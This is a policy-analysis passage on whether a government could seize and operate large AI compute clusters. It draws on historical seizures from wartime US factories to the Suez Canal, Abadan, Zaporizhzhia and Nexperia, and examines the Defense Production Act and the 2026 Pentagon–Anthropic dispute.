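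Satya Nadella reassured customers in an interview, On with Kara Swisher's *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman* (2023), saying, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He added that Microsoft also had the intellectual property rights to keep serving and developing OpenAI's models if OpenAI disappeared. He said Microsoft's engineers already worked "below them, above them, around them", building infrastructure and tools and optimizing kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations.

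Nadella's claim about serving OpenAI's models is easy to believe, because Microsoft was already selling access to them through its own cloud. His claim about developing them further is more doubtful, and nobody tested it, because Altman and the board reached an agreement on November 21 and the staff stayed. Nadella also had good reason to sound confident, since Microsoft had built many of its products on the models.

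Microsoft's actions that week suggest that it didn't think rights and chips were enough. On the day of the dismissal, Microsoft (2023) said its agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need". Two days later, Nadella (2023) announced that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. The company may partly have wanted to keep them away from competitors, but it was willing to hire hundreds of expensive people whose work it already had the right to use.

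The staff had unusual leverage because a company with plenty of chips was offering them jobs. Malik noted that hired researchers still need large-scale computing to build and run models. If a government seized one laboratory's cluster, the laboratory's researchers could probably find jobs and chips at a competitor, unless the law required them to stay. If it seized every large cluster in the country, researchers would have fewer places to go, but they could still retire, move abroad or work slowly.

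A government would also start with much less than Microsoft, which had rights under a contract and engineers who had spent years working with OpenAI's systems. Officials who wanted a similar fallback would have to arrange for the code, the rights and some trained people well before any emergency.

### The US government's own engineers

The US government employs many technical people, but few of them have run large AI clusters. The table lists the main groups it might call on as of late 2026.

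| Group | Number of people | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's national laboratories | About 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff | Research, including the operation of large supercomputers |
| US Tech Force | About 500 | Early-career technologists serving two years in federal agencies |
| War Force | Hundreds planned | Engineers with AI and data skills for the Pentagon |
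| Army Reserve's Detachment 201 | Seven commissioned since 2025 | Technology executives who advise the Army part-time |

The national laboratories have the most relevant experience. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer has more than 37,000 GPUs and Argonne's Aurora has more than 63,000, so their operators are used to daily failures. They could probably learn to run the network, storage and scheduler of a seized cluster in some weeks. But Frontier uses AMD's chips and Aurora uses Intel's, and neither machine resembles Amazon's or Google's systems. Only a small share of the 40,000 work on such machines, and those who do are already busy with them. Contractors also employ most laboratory staff, so the government would usually need a contractor's help to reassign them.

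The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up research with AI, has brought the laboratories more money and attention. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July. In October the department counted 297 projects in the program's first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). These are research projects, and many draw on people who already work at the laboratories, so they don't provide spare staff to run a data center. The program's demands on research budgets are already contentious. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that its head, Darío Gil, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

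The US Tech Force is the government's main attempt to hire technologists in large numbers. It launched in December 2025, after the federal government lost more than 300,000 employees in a year, and aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. That may be enough to attract a promising network engineer, but even the top salary is about 4% of Malik's $5 million figure for an AI researcher.

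Tech Force hiring took much longer than planned. In May 2026 the program had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" in Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Some of the delay came from confusion over rules such as the priority for laid-off federal employees. An emergency order might waive those rules, but new graduates would still lack experience with a 100,000-chip cluster.

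The Tech Force is nevertheless large by the government's recent standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares it with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, which had 70 fellows in its 2024 group. The Pentagon has since started its own version, the War Force, which plans to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems, according to Jamison's *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (2026).

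The Army can recruit experienced people through the reserves without asking them to leave their jobs. On June 10, 2026, it commissioned three more executives into Detachment 201, from the internet company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill and, formerly, Reddit (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). Earlier members included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. These executives know whom to call at a supplier, which could save days in an emergency, but seven advisers are too few to staff even one shift. They may also have divided loyalties. Ethics watchdogs were already asking about conflicts of interest (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*), and the concern would be greater if the Army wanted a member's help in taking over a competitor's data center.

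Harper (2026), in *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*, described a broader Navy plan to commission technology experts directly as reserve officers. A reserve of cluster operators would be more useful for a requisition than a reserve of executives, particularly if its members trained on the machines they might have to run. But many would presumably work for the companies that operate those machines, so calling them up could take engineers away from other clusters the government wanted to keep running.

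The government could probably assemble the few dozen people needed to run a cluster of Nvidia GPUs, mostly from the national laboratories and suppliers. Assembling a team for other chips would take longer. These programs provide no evidence that the government could assemble a research team able to match a leading AI laboratory's.

### AI agents as substitutes

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, could make a small crew more productive. They are most useful for jobs that otherwise require days of reading. An agent can search the logs of thousands of servers, work out what an undocumented program does, or write the configuration files for a replacement scheduler. If officials have the tenant's code, an agent could explain much of it faster than a newly hired engineer. It could not recover knowledge that the old staff never wrote down.

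Agents have already helped the startup Reactor move a model to Amazon's chips, but they have had mixed results in diagnosing hardware faults. They would have to be very reliable to keep a large synchronous training run going without experienced people, though an inference service could tolerate much worse agents. Suppose a training run on 100,000 chips fails twice in every hour of running, and agents fix 95% of the failures instantly. A human crew fixes the other 5%, taking 3.3 hours each time, as the Korean specialists typically did. Each hour of running then causes an average of 2 × 0.05 × 3.3 = 0.33 hours of downtime, so the cluster loses about a quarter of its time. If agents fixed 99% of failures, it would lose about 6%.

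To repair a cluster unaided, an AI agent needs administrative access to thousands of servers, and one mistaken command could erase disks that officials meant to preserve. A cautious crew would have a person approve risky commands, and that person has to understand them. Agents can therefore replace some of the experienced engineers a government needs more easily than all of them. They also cannot replace a cable or produce an encryption key that the owner holds elsewhere.

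The strongest agents belong to the companies whose clusters a government might seize. Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse to supply agents for a takeover of its own data center, or close the government's account when the takeover began. A competitor might be willing to help, or might worry that its own cluster would be next. The government could still use any copies already running on its own systems, and Anthropic says it cannot shut down such copies of its agents. Those copies would stop improving without the company's updates, and the contract for them might not allow this use.

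Open-weight models avoid that dependence. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 at command-line work, which is much of what cluster engineers do. A crew could load Kimi onto the first few servers it reset and use the model to help with the rest. An agency that ruled out Chinese models could use Amazon's Ergo, a somewhat weaker agent. It would be sensible to choose the model, connect it to the necessary tools and test it on a smaller cluster before a takeover, because the crew would have little time in the first week to find out which of the model's answers were wrong.

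## What happened when governments seized complex facilities

There is no well-documented case of a government seizing a large AI cluster and running it without its owner. The nearest evidence comes from seizures of other facilities that depended on skilled staff, including aircraft plants, a canal and a nuclear power station. Some were working normally within days, while others produced little or nothing for years. Losing skilled people was not always the main cause of the failures.

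### American factories in the Second World War

*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen seizures of American companies during wartime labor disputes. Officials usually wanted to end a strike or make an employer obey a ruling, and then hand the company back. They rarely tried to replace the workforce.

North American Aviation, which made about 20% of US military planes, was an early case. Workers at its Los Angeles plant went on strike on June 5, 1941. Four days later, after a fight at the picket line, soldiers with bayonets dispersed the strikers, arrested about 20 people and secured the factory, according to the LA Daily Mirror's *North American Aviation Strike* (2011). *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official Army history, reports that employment returned to normal and production resumed within three days. The Army gave the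 plant back after three weeks.

The Army didn't have to learn how to build a bomber, because the people who knew how went back to work. The United States also already owned unfinished aircraft, raw material and machinery at the plant, as Roosevelt noted in his seizure order.

At Air Associates, a smaller aircraft company in New Jersey, the obstacle was the management, which had ignored a federal board's recommendations. Production again resumed within three days, but the Army stayed for almost nine weeks. TIME reported that the Army forced the directors to elect new managers and then left the plant to them. At the Federal Shipbuilding yards, also in New Jersey, the company's officers stayed on during a Navy takeover and gave what the Navy called "damned good advice".

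One evening in August 1942, the Army took over S.A. Woods, a Boston company that made shells. The night shift kept working without interruption, and the Army fired the company's president a few days later (HUB History, *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*). But officials generally preferred to keep managers. In a November 1944 seizure order, Roosevelt told the secretary of war to let the existing management continue "to the maximum degree possible".

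#### Montgomery Ward

The Army had much less help from the managers of Montgomery Ward, a retailer with about 600 stores and 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey the National War Labor Board's orders to recognize a union. In April 1944 the government seized the company's Chicago headquarters and plants, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office. Waxman and Weitzman point out that Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. The government gave the property back in less than two weeks.

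When the Army returned in December, Major General Joseph Byron left Avery at his desk and moved into the office next door. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so Byron's officers found the records themselves. Within a week Avery had no work to do, according to TIME's *The Army's Here Again*.

The Army kept its part of the business until October 1945. TIME's *Experiment Querulous* reported that 75 officers, 50 enlisted personnel and 15 civilians ran the operation, which included only ten of the company's 640 retail stores. They supervised the company's regular employees, who continued to do most of the work. The stores ran well, although the Army paid out $1.2 million more than it took in and recovered only $719,320 of that from the company. Avery's opposition hadn't stopped the stores from operating, but he canceled the union terms as soon as he regained control, so the seizure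 didn't achieve its main purpose.

#### Slow work and second-string staff

Workers who stay can also work slowly, which the Army found harder to deal with than a strike. The two sides often disagreed about whether a slowdown was happening. In a spring 1942 survey, 17% of Detroit-area workers admitted to slowing production. At an aircraft plant in Des Moines, output fell by as much as 35 to 38% after a federal board rejected a pay increase, and returned to normal once the workers were satisfied with their wages.

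The government had not seized these factories, but the figures make jhallard's guess about reluctant AI engineers more believable. At one Detroit plant, two men had been making 592 shells a shift until strangers threatened to beat them unless they cut production to 550. A slowdown would probably be harder to detect in a data center, because a supervisor can count shells but can't easily tell how long an unfamiliar network fault should take to diagnose.

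Officials sometimes accepted the loss of experienced managers. In 1942 the Treasury removed executives from General Aniline, a chemical and film company with German ties that made 90% of the khaki dye for US uniforms. TIME's *Strange Doings at Aniline* reported the Treasury's view that the company's war production was standardized enough for less experienced people to continue it. The Treasury was also willing to wreck the company rather than risk sabotage. This forecast came from the officials who removed the executives, so it is weak evidence about output. But it shows that they distinguished between repeating a known process and developing a new one, which is also the distinction that matters for AI staff.

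### The Suez Canal

Egypt kept the Suez Canal open in 1956 after most of its experienced pilots had left. In July, President Nasser had nationalized the British- and French-owned company that ran the canal. Every ship needed a pilot to guide it through the narrow, 103-mile canal, and most of the pilots were foreign. Many people in Britain said Egypt couldn't run the canal without them.

The pilots worked for the new Egyptian authority for about seven weeks before 93 of them walked out at midnight on September 14. TIME's *Nasser Reacts* reported that 65 remained, of whom only 33 had much experience of the canal. If all those who left were experienced, the canal lost almost three-quarters of its experienced pilots.

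The first convoy, with 13 ships, set off two and a half hours later, and a second, with 29, arrived on schedule the same day. TIME's *Under New Management* reports that 301 ships passed through in the first week after the walkout. This was barely below the average for the previous seven weeks, which was about 304, or (2,432 − 301) / 7, since 2,432 ships had passed through in the eight weeks after the seizure. The Egyptians ran two convoys a day instead of three for a few days, then went back to three.

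The remaining pilots managed this partly by working very hard. The canal was handling 43 ships a day, so 65 pilots would each have had to make about two trips every three days if one pilot took each ship the whole way. TIME's correspondent traveled with an Egyptian pilot who was making his third full trip in five days and called the work "really killing".

Egypt also found replacements quickly. Within a week it was training 50 to 60 volunteers from several countries. One of them, a former pilot from Germany's Kiel Canal, took notes beside the Egyptian pilot on the bridge. Fifteen Soviet and four Yugoslav pilots had arrived, and another 60 Egyptians were due to start after only a month's training.

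Some luck was involved. The weather was calm at first, and some British and French ships went around Africa instead, which helped prevent queues. Only seven of the available pilots met the old company's standard for the largest ships. Insurers raised their rates for the canal by 150%, and a single accident could have closed it for days.

The canal closed a few weeks later because Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt and wrecks blocked the waterway. When Egypt began to reopen it in 1957, clearing the way for larger ships took weeks, according to *Egypt begins to reopen the Suez Canal after crisis* (2010). The replacement pilots also coped after the canal reopened. In June 1957 a British minister told Parliament that he had not heard of any of the British pilots seeking or being offered their jobs back (Hansard, 1957). A year later a member of Parliament said that more ships were using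 the canal than before the pilots left (Hansard, 1958).

The encyclopedia entry *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)* says that Egypt's smooth operation of the canal seemed to deprive Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, of his clearest reason for using force.

### The Abadan refinery

Iran's seizure of the Abadan oil refinery five years earlier went much worse. The refinery belonged to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, and FCDO Historians' *What the Butler saw* (2022) calls it Britain's biggest single overseas asset. Iran nationalized the refinery in the spring of 1951. By early October nearly all of the 3,500 British oilmen had gone home, and the last 322 technicians left on a British cruiser, according to TIME's *Darkness in Abadan*. Exports took about three years to recover.

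The dates don't support the conclusion that the Abadan refinery failed because its experts left. It had already closed by August 1, two months before the last British staff left (The Press' *Work Stops at Abadan* (1951)). In late August, 360 British employees were still there as a skeleton staff, according to Papers Past's *Withdrawal of Britons*.

The immediate problem was that Iran had no outlet for the oil. Anglo-Iranian's tankers had stopped collecting it, and the storage tanks filled up. Iran had almost no tankers of its own, and Britain threatened legal action against anyone who bought the oil. Anglo-Iranian made up for the loss by increasing production at its other refineries (Norouzi, 2025, *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*). Even a full British staff could not have kept the refinery busy under these conditions.

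The loss of staff still mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Prime Minister Mossadegh's government expelled the remaining experts because they had not agreed to work for the new national oil company, according to The Mossadegh Project's *Text of Premier Mossadegh’s Order*. When the last foreign technicians left one of the main oilfields, no Iranian officials had arrived to take charge. Iranian engineers later ran part of the refinery to supply the home market, but nobody found out whether they could have run all of it, because the boycott removed most of the reason to try. Large exports resumed only in late 1954, after a coup overthrew Mossadegh and a group of Western oil companies agreed to produce and sell the oil.

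### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian forces captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. At first they left its Ukrainian staff in charge of the reactors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over conflicting instructions for Zaporizhzhia staff* describes employees receiving contradictory orders after Russia set up its own operating company.

In October 2022 President Putin declared the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant Russian property. The staff then had to sign contracts with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, or leave. Their Ukrainian employer, Energoatom, urged them not to sign, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency called the pressure on staff unacceptable. The Stimson Center's *The Enduring Risk of Human Error at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* links reported violence and torture to the shortage of staff. In February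 2024 Russia barred the last 120 Energoatom employees from the site (Arms Control Association's *Russia Bars Ukrainian Operators From Zaporizhzhia*).

The exiled mayor of the plant's town said in *Only a minority of Zaporizhzhia NPP employees went to work* that just over 2,000 of about 11,000 employees had signed. Energoatom's head said 3,000 had, according to 112.ua's *Energoatom named the number of ZNPP employees who betrayed Ukraine*. Rosatom employed about 4,500 people there in 2024, so if either estimate is right, it had brought in or hired roughly 1,500 to 2,500 others. The mayor said that some were specialists from Rosatom's other nuclear plants.

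The staff losses did not cause the reactors to stop supplying power. The last of the six was disconnected from the grid in September 2022, before the ultimatum over contracts and while Ukrainians were still operating the plant. Fighting had repeatedly cut the power lines, and a reactor needs outside electricity to cool safely. By August 2026 the plant had lost all outside power 25 times, 13 of them in four months (Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*). In 2023 it also lost its main source of cooling water when the Kakhovka dam collapsed. Even with its entire prewar staff, the plant could not have safely returned to normal operation.

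Staffing probably makes a restart even harder. The plant told the IAEA that it had enough qualified staff for shut-down reactors, though it also had 800 vacancies. Energoatom claims that only 22 reactor operators remain, and one of its advisers says training one takes around ten years (Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators*). Energoatom wants the plant back, so it has reason to emphasize the shortage, and Rosatom has reason to deny it. Independent inspectors have confirmed part of the problem. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the training center had 119 of its original 260 instructors, and the IAEA has been concerned about reduced maintenance staff and limited spare parts (World Nuclear News' *Staff levels at Zaporizhzhia in spotlight*).

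The new holder has therefore recruited enough people to look after idle reactors, but it has not shown that it could run all six. The two tasks differ partly in risk. The US Department of Energy's *ZNPP Factsheet* (2024) warns that losing even a few experienced, licensed operators can have a large effect on safety.

### Nexperia

In the Nexperia case, supply broke down even though the government took no machines and almost all of the staff stayed. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and electronics. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions under a law it had last invoked in 1952. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply, while ordinary production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes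 Goods Availability Act* (2025).

The government feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving assets and technology abroad. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and removed Wingtech's control over the voting rights on its shares. China had already responded on October 4 by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products from China, as Just Auto reported.

That was enough to cause shortages because Nexperia made its chips in stages on two continents. Plants in Germany and Britain produced silicon wafers covered with circuits, and a plant in China cut up many of them and assembled the finished chips. The Chinese unit soon accused the Dutch headquarters of stopping wafer shipments, which it said could affect its deliveries (Associated Press (2025)).

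Nexperia's chips are simple, but a car may contain hundreds of them. Honda and Nissan had to cut production, according to Al Jazeera's *The Netherlands suspends takeover of Nexperia easing tensions with China* (2025). But Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025) reported that normal production had continued throughout. Both reports could be true because a factory in Hamburg can make wafers normally while carmakers run out of finished chips.

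On November 19, after China had eased its restrictions, the Dutch government suspended its order. Supply had not fully recovered, and Nexperia (2025) said that day that full recovery still required cooperation from its Chinese entities. The court's separate ruling against Zhang remained in force. Over the seven weeks, the Dutch government had kept control of the company's decisions in Europe, but this gave it little control in China.

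### Russia's plan for abandoned servers

Russia considered something closer to a seizure of computing power in March 2022, after Western cloud companies began to leave. The newspaper Kommersant reported that the government might run out of data storage within about two months. On March 9 the digital ministry met representatives of companies with large data centers, including Sber, Rostelecom and Yandex (OODA Loop's *Russia Faces IT Crisis With Only Two Months of Data Storage Capacity*).

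According to Data Center Dynamics' *Russian govt faces computing shortage due to sanctions*, Russian officials were preparing to buy all the capacity at commercial data centers, possibly including equipment that other customers had already rented. They were also preparing to take over the computing resources of foreign companies that were withdrawing. The takeover is much closer to requisitioning a cluster, because it would have given the government servers whose owners had gone, while the purchases would have left Russian operators running their own machines.

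It is unclear whether the government took the foreign servers. Within days, the same ministry also proposed removing import duties on computer equipment for six months (ICT.Moscow (2022)), so it was not relying on seizures alone. bne IntelliNews' *Russian siloviki could devour limited IT resources* later reported that the country's largest technology companies were still short of servers and storage. If officials did take abandoned equipment, it was not enough to end the shortage. The episode provides little evidence about whether they could have made the equipment work.

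### How a cluster compares

The table compares the cases that had a clear result. Most facilities did well on some conditions and badly on others.

| Case | Skilled staff who stayed | Substitutes | Dependence on outsiders | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American Aviation, 1941 | Nearly all | Not needed | Low | Continue existing production | Resumed within three days |
| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | Most employees, but not the top managers | 140 Army staff | Low | Run stores and warehouses | Continued |
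| Suez Canal, 1956 | 65 pilots, 33 of them experienced | Ship pilots from other countries | Moderate | Guide ships through one at a time | Fewer convoys for a few days |
| Abadan refinery, 1951 | Iranian workers; nearly all the British left | Few | Very high: foreign tankers and buyers | Refine oil for export | Little exported for about three years |
| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Fewer than half | Rosatom's staff at other plants | High: power, water and spare parts | Run six reactors safely | Stopped in September 2022 |
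| Nexperia, 2025 | Nearly all, but not the chief executive | None quickly | Very high: assembly in China | Make simple chips in several countries | Shortages; recovery incomplete after seven weeks |

The wartime factory seizures are a good guide to seizing a cluster only if the cluster's engineers are willing to work. Seizing North American ended the strike that had stopped production, and the Army gave Montgomery Ward's employees raises. A government that took a cluster from an unwilling laboratory would start a dispute with people who had been working normally. The Colossus 1 handover resembles the factory seizures more closely than that case would, because the owner wanted the new arrangement to succeed.

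Running an open-weight model on Nvidia GPUs is more like running the Suez Canal. Pilots from elsewhere already knew how to handle ships but had to learn the canal, much as an engineer from a cloud company would have to learn the particular cluster. Both kinds of work also divide into separate jobs, so one failure usually doesn't stop the rest, though a grounded ship can block the whole canal.

Egypt had some advantages that a government seizing a cluster might not. It kept about a quarter of the experienced pilots. If a cluster kept the same share of the 21 people needed to staff five posts around the clock, it would have about five people, enough for one post. Egypt also had seven weeks between the seizure and the walkout to recruit replacements. If a cluster's engineers leave on the first day, officials will need to have found replacements beforehand.

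As at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, a reduced crew may be able to maintain the equipment for a large synchronous training run without being able to run it at full scale. But mistakes are far less serious in a data center, so a team there can learn by trial and error, as a reactor crew cannot. Using the plant as a guide would therefore overestimate how long it would take to train a substitute crew for a cluster. Zaporizhzhia is a more realistic guide to what happens to staff when the old employer and the new holder give them opposite orders.

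A cluster may depend on an outside system, such as a control plane in another country, much as Nexperia depended on its Chinese assembly plant. The cluster could fail much faster, because an operator can revoke an account in seconds, while carmakers had some chips in stock. But a cluster that has been wiped and restarted under local control needs few daily deliveries apart from electricity, and an inference service can run for weeks without spare parts.

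A government also does not have to sell what the cluster produces. Iran needed foreign tankers and customers for its oil, but a ministry can use a model for its own work without finding outside buyers. A boycott would be more damaging if the government wanted to rent out the machines, or needed a rival laboratory to install its own model on them.

Clusters differ from the older facilities most in their encryption and remote administration. Montgomery Ward's managers could refuse to hand over the books, but anyone who found them in the building could read them. Avery could manage the company by telephone but could not lock the cash registers that way. A cluster's owner may be able to make its files unreadable by withholding the encryption keys, and to lock officials out of its machines by disabling the accounts that control them. Egypt's quick success at Suez is therefore most relevant to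 a cluster after officials have obtained those accounts or replaced the systems that depend on them.

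## Whether the law can compel firms and engineers to cooperate

Officials who lack a cluster's passwords, software and staff could leave it where it is and order its operator to run it for them. In the United States they would probably use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The firm would carry out the order with its own engineers and systems, so the government wouldn't have to replace them, but the order wouldn't oblige any particular engineer to stay at the firm.

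### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act soon after the Korean War began. It originally included powers to requisition property, control wages and settle labor disputes, but Congress let them expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president can therefore use the Act to give orders to a firm that runs a data center, but not to take the data center itself.

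Those orders come under Title I of the Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the powers it contains:

- Priority: the firm must fill the government's order before its other orders.
- Compelled acceptance: the firm must take on a contract that it might have turned down.
- Allocation: the president directs how firms distribute materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions.

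Agencies routinely use the priority power, and issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to a government count cited in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so it is hard to predict how broadly courts would interpret it. The Act's definition of facilities includes services relating to the use of a building, which could arguably cover the work of running a data center.

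A person who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is too small to matter to a large AI company, but its executives would presumably take the risk of prison seriously.

The president must make special findings before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the test, which requires that the material be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. The test would therefore matter more if a president rationed AI chips nationwide than if one agency ordered time on one cluster.

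A Commerce Department rule, 15 CFR 700.13, lets firms reject a rated order on several grounds. A firm may refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, or an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. It may also refuse to supply an item it makes or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. The Commerce Department can override these grounds. A firm normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order, depending on the order's rating, but the rule shortens this to hours for some emergencies.

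Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended them to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The law took effect on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. These powers were therefore still in force on December 5, but would expire on December 11 unless Congress extended them again.

Congress last let the Act lapse in the fall of 2025. Haynes Boone explains that during the lapse firms still had to perform their existing rated contracts, but agencies could not issue new ones. Agencies could arguably still place new orders under existing rated contracts. A lapse would therefore harm a government most if it had no contract with the cluster's operator when the emergency began.

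A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to September 2031 but narrow Title I. Under the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service, a president could use the priority powers only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit might do little to stop a president from taking over computing capacity, since the president declares national emergencies.

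### Computing time, an existing model and a new one

The Act is easiest to use for computing time when the operator already rents out capacity, as SpaceX does. A rated order would put the government ahead of other customers for a service the firm already sells. Haynes Boone notes that the Act also protects a firm from breach-of-contract claims by customers whose orders it delays to comply with a rated order. If SpaceX moved Anthropic off some chips to make room for the Pentagon, Anthropic would probably have no claim against SpaceX.

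A laboratory that uses a cluster only for its own research could reject the order under the own-use exception. The Commerce Department would then have to override the exception, or the president would have to use allocation. If either step worked, the government would get working machines and the people who run them, but not a tenant's weights or code. That would be enough to serve an open-weight model.

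Ordering an existing model is nearly as simple if the firm already sells it and the government accepts the usual terms. The firm runs the model on its own systems and keeps the weights. Legal difficulties arise when the government wants to use the model in ways the firm forbids.

According to Rozenshtein, government lawyers would probably argue that the model is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different contractual terms. They could add that the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. The firm would probably reply that its restrictions are part of the service, so an unrestricted version is a product it has never offered. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors the government, but cites another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither argument was "a slam dunk".

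An order to train a new model, or to retrain an existing one so that it stops refusing certain requests, is harder to defend. The government could cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have also read the Act to let them order products that a firm doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, objects that Congress would have needed to grant this power clearly in the law, and didn't. The Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when officials claim very broad powers from ambiguous statutes. A firm could also argue that forced retraining makes it express values it rejects, which would raise unsettled First Amendment questions.

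Firms have sometimes made new products under the Act without resisting. General Motors had never sold ventilators before the COVID-19 pandemic, but in April 2020 it accepted a rated contract for 30,000 of them and delivered them by about the end of August. It had begun working with Ventec, an experienced ventilator maker, before it received the contract, so the order mostly sped up work it had already chosen to do.

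### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The US government came close to testing these arguments in February 2026. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed the previous July, kept the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted those terms by February 27.

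Anthropic refused on February 26. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk instead of ordering it to provide the model. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national defense and the other as essential.

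The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. A&O Shearman, a law firm, explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under one of them. The results differed:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under the other statute. The judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported.
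- On September 25 the Washington appeals court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude as a risk in its own systems.

Neither ruling decides whether the government could have compelled the company to provide Claude, because the Pentagon never ordered it to do so. But the appeals court's refusal in April to suspend the designation suggests how judges might approach such an order in wartime. According to MeriTalk, the court sided with the government after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

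The designation was almost useless as a way to get a model, because it meant the Pentagon's own users had to give up a product they had been relying on. It could still frighten other firms into accepting the Pentagon's terms, and Rozenshtein reported that several competitors had already done so for unclassified work. The legal threat against Anthropic was narrower than it first sounded. Government lawyers said that the designation later struck down in San Francisco would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

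On November 26, 2026, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy had considered invoking the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive. A Pentagon official denied that Hegseth, his deputy or the under secretary had proposed this. The Act does not let a president choose a company's executives, but an administration official told the newspaper that the Act could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military projects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. Huang got the job back after Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with him and reassured the directors. If the report is accurate, officials considered using the Act as a threat to get something they could not lawfully order. The same threat could persuade a cluster's owner to cooperate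 without an order.

### Taking the property instead

Two older laws still let a president seize a plant. Under the Military Selective Service Act, the president can order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the firm refuses, the president can take over its plant and run it. Title 10 of the US Code gives the president a similar power in wartime or when war is imminent. Both laws provide for up to three years in prison and fines of up to $50,000.

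It is doubtful that either law covers an AI cluster. Congress wrote them for factories and mines that produce physical goods, while a data center mostly sells a service. Government lawyers might argue that a trained model is a product, but it would be harder to argue that a month of computing time is one.

Both laws also allow seizure only after a firm has refused. Officials would therefore take possession from a firm that was already resisting them and had some warning, which it could have used to move its encryption keys or encourage its engineers to leave. Seizure is the government's strongest legal power over the machines, but it becomes available when the firm is least likely to help run them.

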